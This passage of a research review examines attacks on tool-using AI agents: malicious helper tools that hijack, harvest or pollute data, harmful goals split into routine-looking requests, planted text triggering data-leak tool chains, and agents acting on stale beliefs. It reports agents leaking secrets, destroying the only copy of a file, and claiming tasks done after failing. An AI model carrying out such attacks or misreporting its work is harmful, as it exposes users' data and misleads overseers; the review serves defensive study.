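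Polluting can happen before or after the legitimate tool runs. A malicious tool that runs earlier can change the legitimate tool's input. In one demonstration, a helper for YouTube searches replaced a query about a political candidate with one about a scandal. In another test, a malicious tool returned the wrong ticker, which turned a request about Netflix shares into one about Nike. An agent that traded on the answer would have bought or sold based on the wrong company's price. A malicious tool that runs later can change the legitimate tool's results. In one example, a tool that claimed to check financial data raised the reported stock prices by 10%.

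In a closure calculation, the malicious tool counts as a new outlet. The model can send anything in its context to a stranger by filling in one of the tool's inputs, even if no legitimate tool can publish anything. The calculation would catch this only if the reviewer had an accurate description of the malicious tool, and the supplier has every reason to prevent that. The supplier can also load the description from a remote server and change it after the review.

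### How Chord tested 66 tools

Li, Cui and colleagues built a scanner called Chord that tests whether a malicious helper can attach itself to a given tool. Chord has three components, each based on a language model, for hijacking, harvesting and polluting. The hijacking component reads the target tool's description and creates two malicious helpers, one to run before the target and one to run after it. It gives a test agent five different tasks for each position. If fewer than three of the five attempts succeed, Chord revises the helper's description and tries again. The harvesting and polluting components test whether the helper can take or alter data.

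The researchers collected 281 tools between October 2024 and March 2025, but could run only 66. They left out those that needed a paid account or a complicated set-up, such as an online shop. The test agents used GPT-4o.

| Attack | LangChain (37 tools) | LlamaIndex (29 tools) | Total (66 tools) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked | 27 | 23 | 50 |
| Data harvested | 27 | 21 | 48 |
| Data polluted | 22 | 23 | 45 |

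The paper rounds the totals down to 75%, 72% and 68%. It calls these tools "vulnerable" even if they contain no programming errors. A malicious helper can offer to prepare the input for a tool that takes a ticker, or a list in an unusual format.

The criterion for counting a tool was lenient, requiring only one success in five rounds with the helper running either before or after the target. A helper with only a 10% chance of success in each round would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent rounds. Most helpers did much better than 10%, though. Among the hijacked tools from each library, the median success rate was 100% when the helper ran first. When the helper ran after the target, the median was 60% for LangChain and 80% for LlamaIndex. Polluting was less reliable, and only half of the affected tools were polluted in two or more of the five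 rounds.

Li, Cui and colleagues also tried four existing defences on ten of the hijacked tools. One marks the boundaries of tool results, one scans the results for injected instructions, one removes tools that the task does not seem to need, and one strips unnecessary data from the model's calls. For helpers that ran first, hijacking succeeded 77.8% of the time without a defence and between 60.5% and 76.9% of the time with one. The harvesting rate for those helpers rose under every defence, from 49.4% to between 50.0% and 59.0%, probably because the sample was small.

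The defences failed because the malicious tool returns ordinary data, in which a scanner finds no instructions, and requests information that seems relevant to the task. Removing unneeded tools worked best overall, but it sometimes removed the legitimate tool too. The researchers also tested IsolateGPT, a system that runs each tool in its own closed environment. Its planner still reads the tool descriptions, and in all ten runs it placed a malicious fare calculator directly after a legitimate tool for estimating taxi fares. IsolateGPT asks the user before sending one tool's data to another, but a user could easily approve sending a fare to a fare calculator.

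### Are more capable models easier to hijack?

XTHP exploits an ability that makes agents useful, which is recognising that one tool's output fits another tool's input. A model that is bad at this should be harder to hijack. Li, Cui and colleagues reran the LangChain attacks on two other models and found this pattern:

| Model | Hijacking success, helper runs first | Hijacking success, helper runs after |
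|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout (17B) | 25.9% | 13.5% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 57.9% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 42.4% |

Llama-4-Scout often called both tools at once or wrote calls that did not work, so it resisted some attacks only because it used tools poorly. The comparison also covered only three models, and Chord had developed the malicious tools using GPT-4o, which could explain part of GPT-4o's higher rate.

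*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) measures how often agents call a malicious tool through WebMCP, a system that lets web pages offer tools to agents. It compares two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with three newer ones, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks on weaknesses in the protocol itself worked almost every time on both generations. For attacks that relied on the wording of a tool's description, which are closer to XTHP, average success was 13 to 18 percentage points lower on the newer models in three test conditions and unchanged in two others.

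The attack's success rate varied widely between models, which the averages do not show. In one wording condition, it worked 38% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6 and 78% on GPT-5.4, which was slightly higher than on the older GPT-4o. So some newer models are no harder to deceive with a tool description than older ones, though newer models are not reliably easier to deceive.

### A user who spreads a goal over several requests

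The remaining route needs no planted text and no malicious tool. The attacker talks to the agent as its user and divides a harmful goal into requests that each look routine. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *STAC*, call this Sequential Tool Attack Chaining. Their main example has three steps:

1. The user asks the agent to compress an important patent document into an archive file to save space.
2. The user asks it to delete the original, since the archive contains everything.
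3. The user asks it to free more space by deleting all archive files.

After the third request, no copy of the document remains. This is an effect chain like the one with the database export and its backup, except that an attacker planned it.

The attacker needs access to the agent, perhaps through a stolen account or an agent that several people share. Someone with that access could just ask the agent to delete the document, but Li, He and colleagues argue that an openly harmful request is easier to catch. They are right if the agent or a monitor would refuse the open request; otherwise, the chain gains the attacker little. They also cite a 2025 Anthropic report on an espionage campaign whose operators divided their work into small, innocent-looking tasks, so real attackers do use this general approach.

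To test it at scale, Li, He and colleagues built an automated process. A language model plans a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last is harmful. A second component runs each call in a simulated environment and repairs the chain if something fails. A third writes a plausible user request for every call except the last. A planner then talks to the agent under test and makes up to three requests for the final call, adjusting each one to the agent's last response. A judge scores the result.

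The process produced 483 cases. Of these, 390 take place in four detailed environments (banking, travel, office work and spam filtering) and the other 93 in 62 simpler ones. Most chains are short, and the average is 2.6 calls. In the main tests, the attacker knew all the tools and data in the environment but could not see the agent's standing instructions or the model's internal workings.

Across eight models, the attack succeeded in 80.0% of cases after one request from the planner and in 91.2% after three. The final success rate was between 91.3% and 95.0% for seven of the models and 77.8% for the eighth, Magistral-Small. Li, He and colleagues attribute the lower rate to Magistral-Small's limited ability, because it rarely refused. No model refused more than 3.5% of the time at any stage.

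### What does the 91.2% measure?

The researchers wrote the earlier part of the conversation themselves and gave it to each agent as if it had already happened, so they tested only the last step. In the patent example, the agent would receive a record of itself compressing the document and deleting the original, and the test would be whether it then deleted the archives. The 91.2% is therefore how often agents took the last step when their history showed them cooperating with all the earlier ones. Some models might have stopped the attack by refusing or questioning an earlier request.

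Li, He and colleagues defend this design by arguing that a real attacker could also fabricate a history, for instance by taking over an account or using software that accepts old message logs. That seems plausible for some systems, but where the harness keeps its own record of the conversation, an attacker would have to get the live agent to produce each step.

They also tested a single request for the same harmful goal, with no earlier conversation. On the 390 cases from the detailed environments, this succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full attack, so most of the success did not depend on spreading the goal over several requests. The difference of 22 percentage points may overstate the effect of the earlier conversation, because the full attack also had up to three attempts at the last step.

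GPT-4.1 planned the chains, directed the attacks and judged the results. Li, He and colleagues note that people did not check its scores and that a judge from a different model family might score differently. The tool calls ran in the simulated environments, so the judge had access to their actual effects, but whether those effects achieved the goal still depended on its judgment. The researchers ran each test once and give no confidence intervals.

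In a further experiment with real tools, the full attack succeeded much less often, in 35.5% of cases. GPT-4.1 had access to a live filesystem server and a live web browser. The attacker saw only the tool schemas (the formal descriptions of each tool and its inputs) and had to discover what files and data existed.

Li, He and colleagues describe this as a comparison on 32 matched tasks, but 35.5% can't be a success rate on 32 tasks, since 11 successes would give 34.4% and 12 would give 37.5%. Their appendix lists 139 scenarios for the full attack, which fits the figure much better. The 32 tasks were used to test an attack without prepared chains, which succeeded 12.5% of the time. On the full set of 356 tasks, the attack without chains succeeded 21.1% of the time, so the measured benefit of preparing a chain depends on which comparison is used.

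The fall from above 90% to 35.5% cannot be attributed to the attacker's ignorance alone, because the tools and tasks also changed. The measured success rate in the live experiment also depends heavily on the judge. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, classified the same runs and counted 52.9% of the attacks as complete.

### Can a warning in the prompt prevent it?

The simplest defence is to add text to the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions). Li, He and colleagues tried five versions of this text on GPT-4.1, using all 483 simulated cases.

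| Added to the system prompt | Attack success after one request | After three requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| An explanation of special marks that set off the user's words | 85.3% | 92.5% |
| A list of ten common mistakes by agents | 85.1% | 93.2% |
| An instruction to summarise the user's overall intent | 79.3% | 87.0% |
| An instruction to weigh harms against benefits before each call | 58.6% | 86.7% |
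| Guidelines drawn from earlier attacks (ToolShield) | 68.5% | 78.1% |

Asking the model to weigh harms and benefits had a large effect at first, but most of it was gone by the third request. ToolShield held up best, but its guidelines came from 124 earlier attacks in the same four environments that supplied most of the test cases, so it might do worse in an unfamiliar setting. With the four prompts that lacked such guidelines, attacks succeeded less often on three other models than on GPT-4.1, but still 74.3% to 92.5% of the time after three requests.

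Knowing the defence did not help the attacker. When the researchers showed the planner the exact wording of the added prompt, its success rate after three requests fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. They think the planner then wrote less natural requests, which gave the agent more reason for suspicion.

All of these defences leave the decision to the model. In the patent example, the model has to work out that the archive now holds the only copy, using information already in the conversation. A general instruction to be careful does not specify which fact matters, and the instruction to weigh harms helps only if the model has identified the harm.

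### Results on newer models

The eight models in the STAC tests date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. The most similar tests on later models use different attacks, so their figures are not directly comparable with those from STAC.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) pitted Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against one another over several turns, with each model serving as both attacker and defender. The attacker won 108 of 945 contests (11.4%). Attackers won 7.9% of contests against Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

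Rates in particular scenarios were much higher than these averages. In a follow-up with Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker, a defending Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed a secret from its session in 38 of 60 contests, compared with 12 of 60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a scenario where the attacker claimed false authority, Claude Opus 4.6 never gave in, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did in 47 of 60 contests. An operator who chose a model by its average could therefore pick the one that is worst at the operator's task. In one contest, Claude Opus 4.6 refused a direct request for a password but included the password in a later explanation. The maintenance agent made much the same mistake when it quoted the configuration file.

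*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents on long tasks, tests combinations of tools more directly. It sorts attacks into five groups, and every model failed most often against attacks that combine tools. The failure rate for this group was 28% for GPT-4o, 48% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 66% for Mistral Large 3. Attacks on the agent's state or authorisation succeeded least often. All three models predate 2026, but two are newer than most of those in the STAC tests. GPT-4o, the oldest, failed least.

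## How common are dangerous tool combinations in real software?

The GitHub case and the XTHP experiments show that an attacker can make an agent combine its tools, but not how often this is possible in published software. Two studies address that question. In a census of MCP servers, Zhao and colleagues counted tools that could contribute to a data leak, whether or not anyone had combined them. *ChainFuzzer* describes a program of the same name that searches agent applications for dangerous chains and counts the effects it can reproduce by running the agent.

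### Three roles in a data leak

Zhao and colleagues presented their census at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They divide a leak into three steps, each needing a tool with a particular role. One tool brings in text that an outsider may have written, another reads private data, and a third sends data out. In the maintenance example, read_issue, read_file and post_comment fill these roles.

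The researchers collected 1,360 servers with a total of 12,230 tools from two public directories and one list of open-source projects. The census covers only servers that a user can download and start in one step.

The researchers then sorted the tools in two stages. In the first, GPT-4o read the descriptions of all the tools on a server and assigned roles to them. Three reviewers checked its answers and settled disagreements by majority vote. This stage flagged 5,666 tools, or 46% of the total. In the second, the researchers ran the flagged tools in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, using automated requests that named the tool to use. Where they could, they planted marked text or fake secrets to see whether the tool picked them up or sent them. GPT-4o read the logs, and three reviewers checked its verdicts.

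After the second stage, 1,062 tools remained (8.7% of the total), spread over 370 servers (27.2%).

| Role | Confirmed tools | Servers with such a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Brings in outside text | 487 | 128 |
| Reads private data | 406 | 155 |
| Sends data out | 190 | 96 |
| At least one of these | 1,062 | 370 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

The paper's breakdown of servers by combination of roles adds up to 368, so its server figures contain a small error. A bigger uncertainty is how much the reviewers relied on GPT-4o. The paper reports that the model found 98% of the relevant tools in the first stage, but the reviewers could see the model's verdict and reasoning when they decided which tools were relevant.

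### A useful function is not yet a vulnerability

The drop from 5,666 tools to 1,062 has two causes that the paper does not separate. Some tools lacked the function their description suggested. Others could not be tested properly, because about 30% of the servers required accounts the researchers could not easily obtain, and other servers depended on complicated software or failed to run. The share of tools with a working role is therefore probably higher than 8.7%, though below 46%.

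The census also seems to undercount tools that both bring in outside text and read private data. It lists only 11, but any tool that reads an inbox does both, since anyone can send an e-mail and most e-mail is private. In their own attack tests, Zhao and colleagues used one mail-reading tool from a Microsoft 365 server to bring in outside text and another from the same server to read private data.

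A confirmed tool usually has nothing wrong with it. The census counts a tool that fetches web pages, for example, because of the function people install it for. A leak can happen in a given installation only if the same agent also has tools for the other two roles, the outsider's text reaches it, the model follows that text, and no permission rule or human approval step stops the calls. An agent with read_issue and post_comment but without read_file has two tools that the census would count, but it has access to few secrets that it could leak.

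Only two servers fill all three roles alone, so most complete sets must come about when someone installs several servers. The census figures allow a rough estimate of how often that would happen if people picked servers from the census at random:

| Servers installed | Chance that all three roles are present |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 20 | 60% |

The real chance is probably higher, because people don't pick servers at random. A web reader, a file reader and an e-mail tool are an ordinary combination for office work, and some harnesses can read files without a server. The roles also tend to belong to different kinds of server, which people install for different reasons. Tools that send data out were most common on communication and e-mail servers (37.0% of them had one), tools that read private data on development and testing servers (29.1%), and tools that bring in outside text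 on social media servers (27.8%).

### Do complete chains work?

Zhao and colleagues also built ten complete chains and attacked them. They chose ten tools for each role, favouring popular ones, and formed nine chains by randomly combining tools across servers. The tenth used three tools from the Microsoft 365 server. For each chain, they published a page or sent a message with planted instructions, and a simulated user then asked the agent to read it. The agent ran in Cursor with the default model setting and with approvals switched off. An attempt counted as a success only if the private data reached the recipient.

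Zhao and colleagues emphasise that nine of the ten chains worked at least once in ten attempts. Across all 100 attempts, the attack succeeded 36 times. The most reliable chain, which fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an e-mail, worked in eight of its ten attempts. The chain that never worked had to fetch web content, look up work plans and then publish them as the name of a music collection. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents are easier to lead through related tools. This seems plausible, but ten chains are too few to establish it.

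The researchers then tested the web page, file and e-mail chain on named models in up to five harnesses. They used three wordings of the planted text and made five attempts at each combination.

| Model | Successful attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45 of 60 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 of 75 | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 of 75 | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 of 75 | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 75 | 0% |
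| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 75 | 0% |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from the second half of 2025, so their results fit the low success rates of simple injections on newer models. Zero successes in 75 attempts could still occur if the true success rate were about 4%. The injections were also fixed texts that nobody had tuned to the model under attack.

The paper also concludes that the same model behaves similarly in different harnesses. GPT-4.1 is a clear exception. It failed to resist 9 of 15 attempts in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, but only 3 of 60 in the other four harnesses combined. An operator who relies on a model's published resistance to attack should therefore check that the test used the same harness.

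Switching off approvals made the attacks easier, but many people work that way. According to Anthropic figures cited by Zhao and colleagues, about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users let an agent run without approvals. The assumption that the user sends the agent directly to the malicious page helps the attacker more. The tests therefore estimate how often an attack succeeds once the agent has read the planted text, but not how often an agent would come across such text.

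### Searching backwards from dangerous operations

ChainFuzzer starts from the harmful end of a tool chain, whereas the census started from individual tools and looked at what each could contribute. Its developers tested ChainFuzzer on 20 open-source agent applications with at least 2,000 GitHub stars (a measure of popularity), including OpenClaw, AutoGPT and LangChain. The 20 applications have 998 tools in total.

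1. The program searches the code of every tool for operations on a list of dangerous ones, such as running a command on the operating system. It traces backwards through the code to check whether the tool's inputs can influence the operation, and ignores tools that always run the same fixed command. This left 199 sink tools.
2. For each sink tool, it looks for other tools that could supply the input, either directly or through a carrier such as a file or database record. A language model discards sequences that make no sense as a task. This produced 2,388 candidate chains.
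3. It writes a request that should lead the agent through the chain, runs the agent, compares the actual calls with the intended ones and revises the request. It accepts a request once the agent has completed the chain five times in a row, which happened for 2,213 chains.
4. It places a harmful test input either in the user's request or in outside data that the agent reads, and checks whether the input reaches the dangerous operation. If the model refuses, the program retries with altered versions of the input.

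In one example from the paper, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they let a stranger's text run as a program on the user's machine.

ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, with GPT-5.1 as the agents' model. Of these, 302 (83%) needed more than one tool.

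| Dangerous operation | Input from the user | Input from outside data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running an operating-system command | 82 | 39 | 121 |
| Sending a request to an internal network address | 44 | 53 | 97 |
| Running program code | 53 | 26 | 79 |
| Running a database query | 29 | 16 | 45 |
| Filling in a text template that can contain code | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| Total | 225 | 140 | 365 |

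The chains the program reports seem mostly accurate. Its developers checked 200 of them by hand and found that every link was real in 183, but they did not estimate how many real chains the program missed. The program took an average of 3.4 hours to search a whole application and about 19 minutes to find the first vulnerability. That is fast enough for application developers to run it before each release, and attackers could run something similar.

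### What counts as one vulnerability?

The paper calls the 365 vulnerabilities "unique" without defining the word. They cannot all be in different tools, because there are only 199 sink tools. Some tools might contain more than one dangerous operation, or several chains might end at the same flawed operation and be counted separately. One chain could also appear in both columns of the table, because the program tests both the user's request and outside data where both are possible. Adding a check to one sink tool might therefore remove several vulnerabilities, so the number of separate repairs could be well below 365. The published figures do not allow an estimate.

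Whether a finding is a vulnerability depends on who uses the agent. In 225 cases, the harmful input came from the user. This is serious when a company runs the agent for the public, because a stranger could run commands on the company's computers. It matters much less when someone runs the agent on their own laptop, where they can already run any command. For a personal installation, the relevant cases are the 140 that start from outside data.

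The tests for a harmful effect also differ between operations. For program code, the effect of the test input had to appear. For operating-system commands, the largest group, the input only had to influence the command that the tool was about to run. Some of these tools are designed to run commands or code, so they would pass the test just by working as intended. The paper reports no confirmation from the applications' developers, who might regard some of the findings as intended behaviour.

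The total of 365 also doesn't show how often a chain would occur in normal use. In the hand-checked sample, the agent completed the chain in only 27% of runs with the program's first draft of a request, even though that draft already spelled out the steps in order. Revising the request raised this to 95%. An ordinary user would not name the steps, and an attacker who can only plant text in a web page can't control the user's wording. Retries after refusals also add a good deal to the total, since the program confirmed 132 vulnerabilities without them. The total of 365 is the better guide to weaknesses in the tools themselves, which remain when someone swaps the model, while 132 is more informative about how well a tool and GPT-5.1 together resist a first attempt.

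The two studies overlap less than their subjects suggest. The census would flag the three tools behind the password leak, but ChainFuzzer would not report the leak, because its network test checks for requests to internal addresses and not for private text being sent out. The census, in turn, counts a command-running tool only for its ability to fetch, read or send data, and Zhao and colleagues leave attacks that run a stranger's program to future work. Neither study would detect an agent that deletes both an export and its backup. Since each covers only some kinds of harm, neither 8.7% of tools nor 19 of 20 applications estimates how common dangerous combinations are in general.

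### The claim about 847 deployed agents

A much more alarming claim circulating online is that 91% of 847 agents in real use were vulnerable to tool-chaining attacks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Autonomous Agents are a Shitshow*, attributed the figure to researchers from Stanford, MIT, Carnegie Mellon, ITU Copenhagen, NVIDIA and Elloe AI Labs. Coinlive, a news site, adds that 289 of the deployments were in healthcare, 247 in finance, 198 in customer service and 113 in code generation. Neither account explains how the researchers chose and got access to the deployments, or what an agent had to do to count as vulnerable.

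Marcus names the first author as Owen Sakawa. The source is probably a paper by Sakawa, Mwaniki and Bello on Zenodo, a repository where anyone can deposit research without peer review. The author and subject match, but the paper's summary in an online catalogue doesn't include the 847 deployments, the 91% figure or a method. The catalogue lists only one affiliation, the Endangered Language Fund, which is not among the institutions Marcus lists, though the catalogue's affiliation may be wrong.

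The existence of the 847 deployments, the involvement of the named institutions and the method behind the 91% are all unconfirmed. The method can greatly change a figure like this. Zhao and colleagues could have reported that 46% of tools were risky from descriptions alone, but they reported 8.7% after testing them. If the 91% comes from reading lists of permissions, it might mean only that most agents can both read data and send it somewhere, which is likely but is little evidence that an attack would work. If it comes from attacks on live hospital and bank systems, it would be a remarkable result, and the operators would have had to agree to the tests.

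Marcus also quotes Sakawa as calling an incident at Moltbook, a platform for agents, the first real-world validation of the threat at scale. Sakawa says a single database exploit compromised 770,000 agents at once. Even if that number is right, the weakness was in one shared database, so the incident is not evidence that agents were led to combine their tools.

### Attacks in actual use

No study has yet measured how often attackers exploit chains of tools in agents that people use. The closest evidence is a report by Coinlive, attributed to the same research, that a monitor stopped 4,782 operations in 30 days across 127 agents in real use, and that 14.6% of flagged operations were genuine attacks. If the flagged operations are the ones it stopped, that would be about 700 attacks, or between five and six per agent in a month. But Coinlive doesn't explain who confirmed the attacks or how many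 involved more than one tool, and this figure is as hard to check as the 91%.

Collections of known incidents are more reliable about individual cases but cannot show how common they are. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogues agent failures and labels some as research demonstrations or responsibly disclosed flaws. The line between a demonstration and real harm is not always clear. In one entry labelled a research demonstration, attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented.

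The registry also sorts cases by a list of ten agent risks from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. The closest category to lateral tool chaining is "Tool Misuse and Exploitation", in which an agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely while staying within its privileges. This category also covers misuse of a single tool, so even a complete count of it would not show how many cases involved chains. Successful leaks may also go unnoticed, since every call was permitted. To estimate a rate, researchers would need logs from a known set of agents in ordinary use, detailed enough to link the call that read the private data to the call that sent it out.

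## How does an agent's picture of its tools come apart from their real state?

The agent that deleted the database export had one false belief, that a backup still existed. This kind of failure can happen with an ordinary combination of tools if a call depends on a belief that is false when the call is made.

Let b be the agent's belief about a single fact, meaning the value its next call depends on, and let x(t) be the true value at time t. The agent has drifted on that fact if b ≠ x(t) when the call takes effect.

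*State Drift in Language-Conditioned Autonomous Agents* (2026), a preprint without peer review, instead defines drift over the whole state, as the share of facts about the environment that are missing or wrong in the agent's notes at each step, summed over the task. This measure shows how the notes worsen over time, but it gives every fact the same weight. An agent that had forgotten forty file sizes would score worse than one that was wrong only about the backup. The preprint's experiments are weak evidence because they use one very small model and measure the coherence of its reasoning by text length.

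### Five causes

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Someone else changed the data | A clean-up program removes the backup after the agent has read it |
| The agent's own call failed or half succeeded | write_file stops halfway through a configuration file, and the agent treats the file as complete |
| A tool kept its form but changed its meaning | A task list that treated priority 1 as the most urgent now treats priority 4 as the most urgent |
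| A summary dropped or altered a reading | "The backup covers March only" becomes "a backup exists" |
| The agent switched to the wrong object | Asked to update "that account", the agent updates another customer with a similar name |

The removed backup and the old priority scale are examples of stale state because the agent's information was once correct. The shortened note about the backup was never correct. In the last example, the agent's records of both customers may be accurate, but it misidentifies which customer "that account" refers to.

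When a call returns an error, the agent often can't tell whether the call took effect. If a payment call times out, the server may have sent the money before the connection dropped. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 mostly small models by replacing the result of their first call with an error, such as a time-out or a server fault. This cut accuracy by roughly 30%. A model earned full credit for repeating the correct call, which is the right response only if the first call did nothing. The test therefore leaves out the harder case, in which the call took effect despite the error.

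Some failed calls produce no error. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites *SilentProbe*, a study of commercial services in which four of five endpoints (addresses that accept calls) ignored an input they did not recognise. An agent that misnames a field then gets a reply that looks like success. The sample is small, but ignoring unrecognised inputs is a design choice that many services could share.

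Agents rely on summaries because their context has limited room. *When Your Coding Agent Acts on a Fact That Changed* (Rapoport, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, first clears old tool results from a long session and then summarises the conversation if necessary. A file that the agent read in full may be reduced to one line that doesn't show which details are missing.

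### How quickly do facts go stale?

A simple model gives a sense of scale for changes that other people and programs make. Suppose the agent reads m facts at the same time, and each then changes at random at an average rate r. The chance that one particular fact is still unchanged after time t is e^(−rt). If the facts change independently, the chance that all of them are unchanged is this number multiplied by itself m times, or e^(−mrt). The chance that at least one is stale is therefore

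P = 1 − e^(−mrt)

If each fact changes once in eight hours on average, the results are as follows.

| Facts the agent relies on | After 5 minutes | After 30 minutes | After 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6% | 22% |
| 5 | 5% | 27% | 71% |
| 20 | 19% | 71% | 99% |

An agent that relies on one such fact would have to reread it about every 25 minutes to keep the chance below 5%. With 20 facts, it would have to reread them all about every 74 seconds. m should count only the facts that the next call depends on, so irrelevant readings in the context do not make the problem worse.

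The independence assumption is often false. Switching a project to another version can change all its settings at once. If all 20 facts always changed together, the chance of a mismatch after 30 minutes would fall from 71% to 6%, but any mismatch would make the agent wrong about all 20. Changes also cluster in working hours and around scheduled jobs, so an agent that reads a backup just before the nightly clean-up faces a much higher risk than one calculated from the average rate. The formula slightly overstates the risk for facts that can change back. It also does not cover bad summaries or mix-ups between customers, which presumably depend more on the number of steps than on elapsed time.

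### Do agents notice that the world has changed?

A changed fact does little harm if the agent notices in time. *STT-Arena* tests whether agents do, using 227 tasks in which something changes partway through and breaks the original plan. In one, the agent ships insulin to a clinic, and an emergency order shortens the clinic's opening hours after the vehicle has left. The agent has to find out about the new hours and send a faster vehicle. In other tasks, a hotel booking expires while the agent is still planning, or a reserved car turns up at a different depot. In 30 tasks, no solution remains, and the agent should tell the user so.

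The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.4% of the tasks, followed by GPT-5.4 with 34.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 33.2%. On the hardest solvable tasks, where one change sets off others, no model reached 25%. Even when one success in eight attempts counted as solving a task, the best model solved fewer than half of them.

These figures do not show that drift caused the other 65% of outcomes. *STT-Arena* names three recurring errors but does not count them. Some agents kept calling the same tools according to the old plan. Others noticed an error but misread it, for example by treating a new regulation as a technical fault. Others changed the plan but stopped without checking that the new one had worked. *STT-Arena* also tested four models with the changes removed, and they did better, so the changes cause some of the failures. A language model wrote the tasks, so some kinds of change may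 be over-represented.

Newer models can still miss a change completely. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents explore an environment and assess how it works before and after it changes. The two assessments were identical in 36.3% of the eligible episodes. The figure was 65.6% for GPT-6-Luna and 54.2% for Qwen3.8-27B. *AdaExploreBench* suggests that the agents' assessments were mostly correct but incomplete, so they could overlook a change in something they had never examined.

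### Experience with a tool that has since changed

Many agents keep past conversations, notes and saved scripts so that they don't have to relearn how a tool works. Xu, Yin and colleagues tested what goes wrong when the tool changes without an announcement. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail service, each in two versions that differ in one detail. For example, the field for an event's participants is called "attendees" in one version of the calendar and "guests" in the other.

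An agent first completed a task on one version, then received a similar task on either the same version or the other one. In a third set of runs, the agent had no earlier task. The services returned the same reply to outdated and correct calls and ignored any field they did not recognise, so an event could end up with no participants. The runs used six models, and a program checked what each service had stored.

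| Agent's earlier experience | Success when the documentation omits what a number means | Success when the documentation is complete |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 88–100% |
| With the current version | 100% | 100% |
| With the other version | 23% | 26–49% |

The results with complete documentation are better evidence that agents neglect to check than the drop from 63% to 23% is. Incomplete documentation didn't give the new meaning of the number, so a careful agent would have had to look at stored data, or make the change and inspect the result. With complete documentation, the agent could have found the answer in one search. In some runs, the tool description in the agent's context already listed the new field, and agents with outdated experience still succeeded only 49% of the time.

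Experience made agents much less likely to search the documentation. Agents without it searched in every run in which only the documentation named the fields, while agents with it searched in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was current. One model detected that a field was no longer listed in the tool's description but used it anyway because the tool had accepted it before. With complete documentation, 347 of 348 failed runs ended with the agent reporting that the task was done.

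Agents with outdated experience succeeded less often as they gained more of it, with success falling from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten. Outdated experience lowered success compared with current experience in every form of memory that Xu, Yin and colleagues tried. The drop was 53 percentage points when the earlier task was still in the conversation, and 20 to 30 points when the agent had only its notes or a saved script.

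Simple remedies had mixed results on agents with outdated experience. Telling the agents that the service had been updated raised their success rate only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation raised it to 99% when placed next to the user's request, but lowered it to 29% when placed in the system prompt. Asking agents to inspect the stored result and correct any error raised the rate to 91%, or to 69% with incomplete documentation, but more than doubled the usual number of model calls.

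The models differed widely around these averages. Qwen3.8-Flash inspected the result after every change and nearly always repaired its mistakes, while three others never did so when the documentation was complete. None of the six is a GPT, Claude or Gemini model. The services were also small and designed not to report errors. A service that rejected unknown fields would have exposed some of the changes at once, though not a number whose meaning had been reversed.

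### Calling a tool by its old name

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) included several of the models missing from that experiment and measured how often agents return to an outdated belief. Each agent receives 28 tools with meaningless names and must learn by trial what each one does while working through five tasks in a row. In the drift condition, seven tools exchange names between one task and the next, so a name that used to call a file reader might now call a network test. Toh and colleagues count a call as stale whenever the agent uses a name that no longer works for its old purpose after an exchange.

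They also gave some models a memory, in which the agent records what each tool does and which steps solved a task.

| Model | Stale calls per task | With memory | Episodes completed | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 3.67 | 2.05 | 25% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.75 | 2.77 | 90% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.38 | 2.76 | 35% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.44 | 90% | 95% |

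Memory clearly reduced stale calls in two models but increased them in Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because the agent did not remove outdated entries. Even so, all four models completed more episodes with memory. Each completion rate comes from only 20 episodes, so one episode changes it by five percentage points.

Some stale calls are unavoidable. A task needs four tools and a quarter of the names move, so on average one needed tool has moved. An agent that hasn't been told about the exchange will probably try that tool's old name once. Claude Sonnet 5 made 2.33 stale calls per task without memory and still completed all 20 drift episodes. The tools in this test only look things up, so a stale call wastes a step. If the old name now belonged to delete_file, one stale call could delete a file.

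The agents also failed to use what they already knew. The seven names move in a ring, so if a name now runs a different tool, the agent can look up that tool's old name, call that name, and continue around the ring until it finds the tool it needs. This takes at most six extra calls. Toh and colleagues calculate an average of 4.25 per task, or 17 over the four tasks that follow an exchange. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed about 72 extra calls in the episodes it completed (152 instead of 81). The comparison is somewhat unfair because the calculation assumes that the agent learned all 28 tools before the first exchange, while Gemini had typically learned about 21. Even so, the agents generally did not discover this method over the later tasks.

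### The right action on the wrong customer

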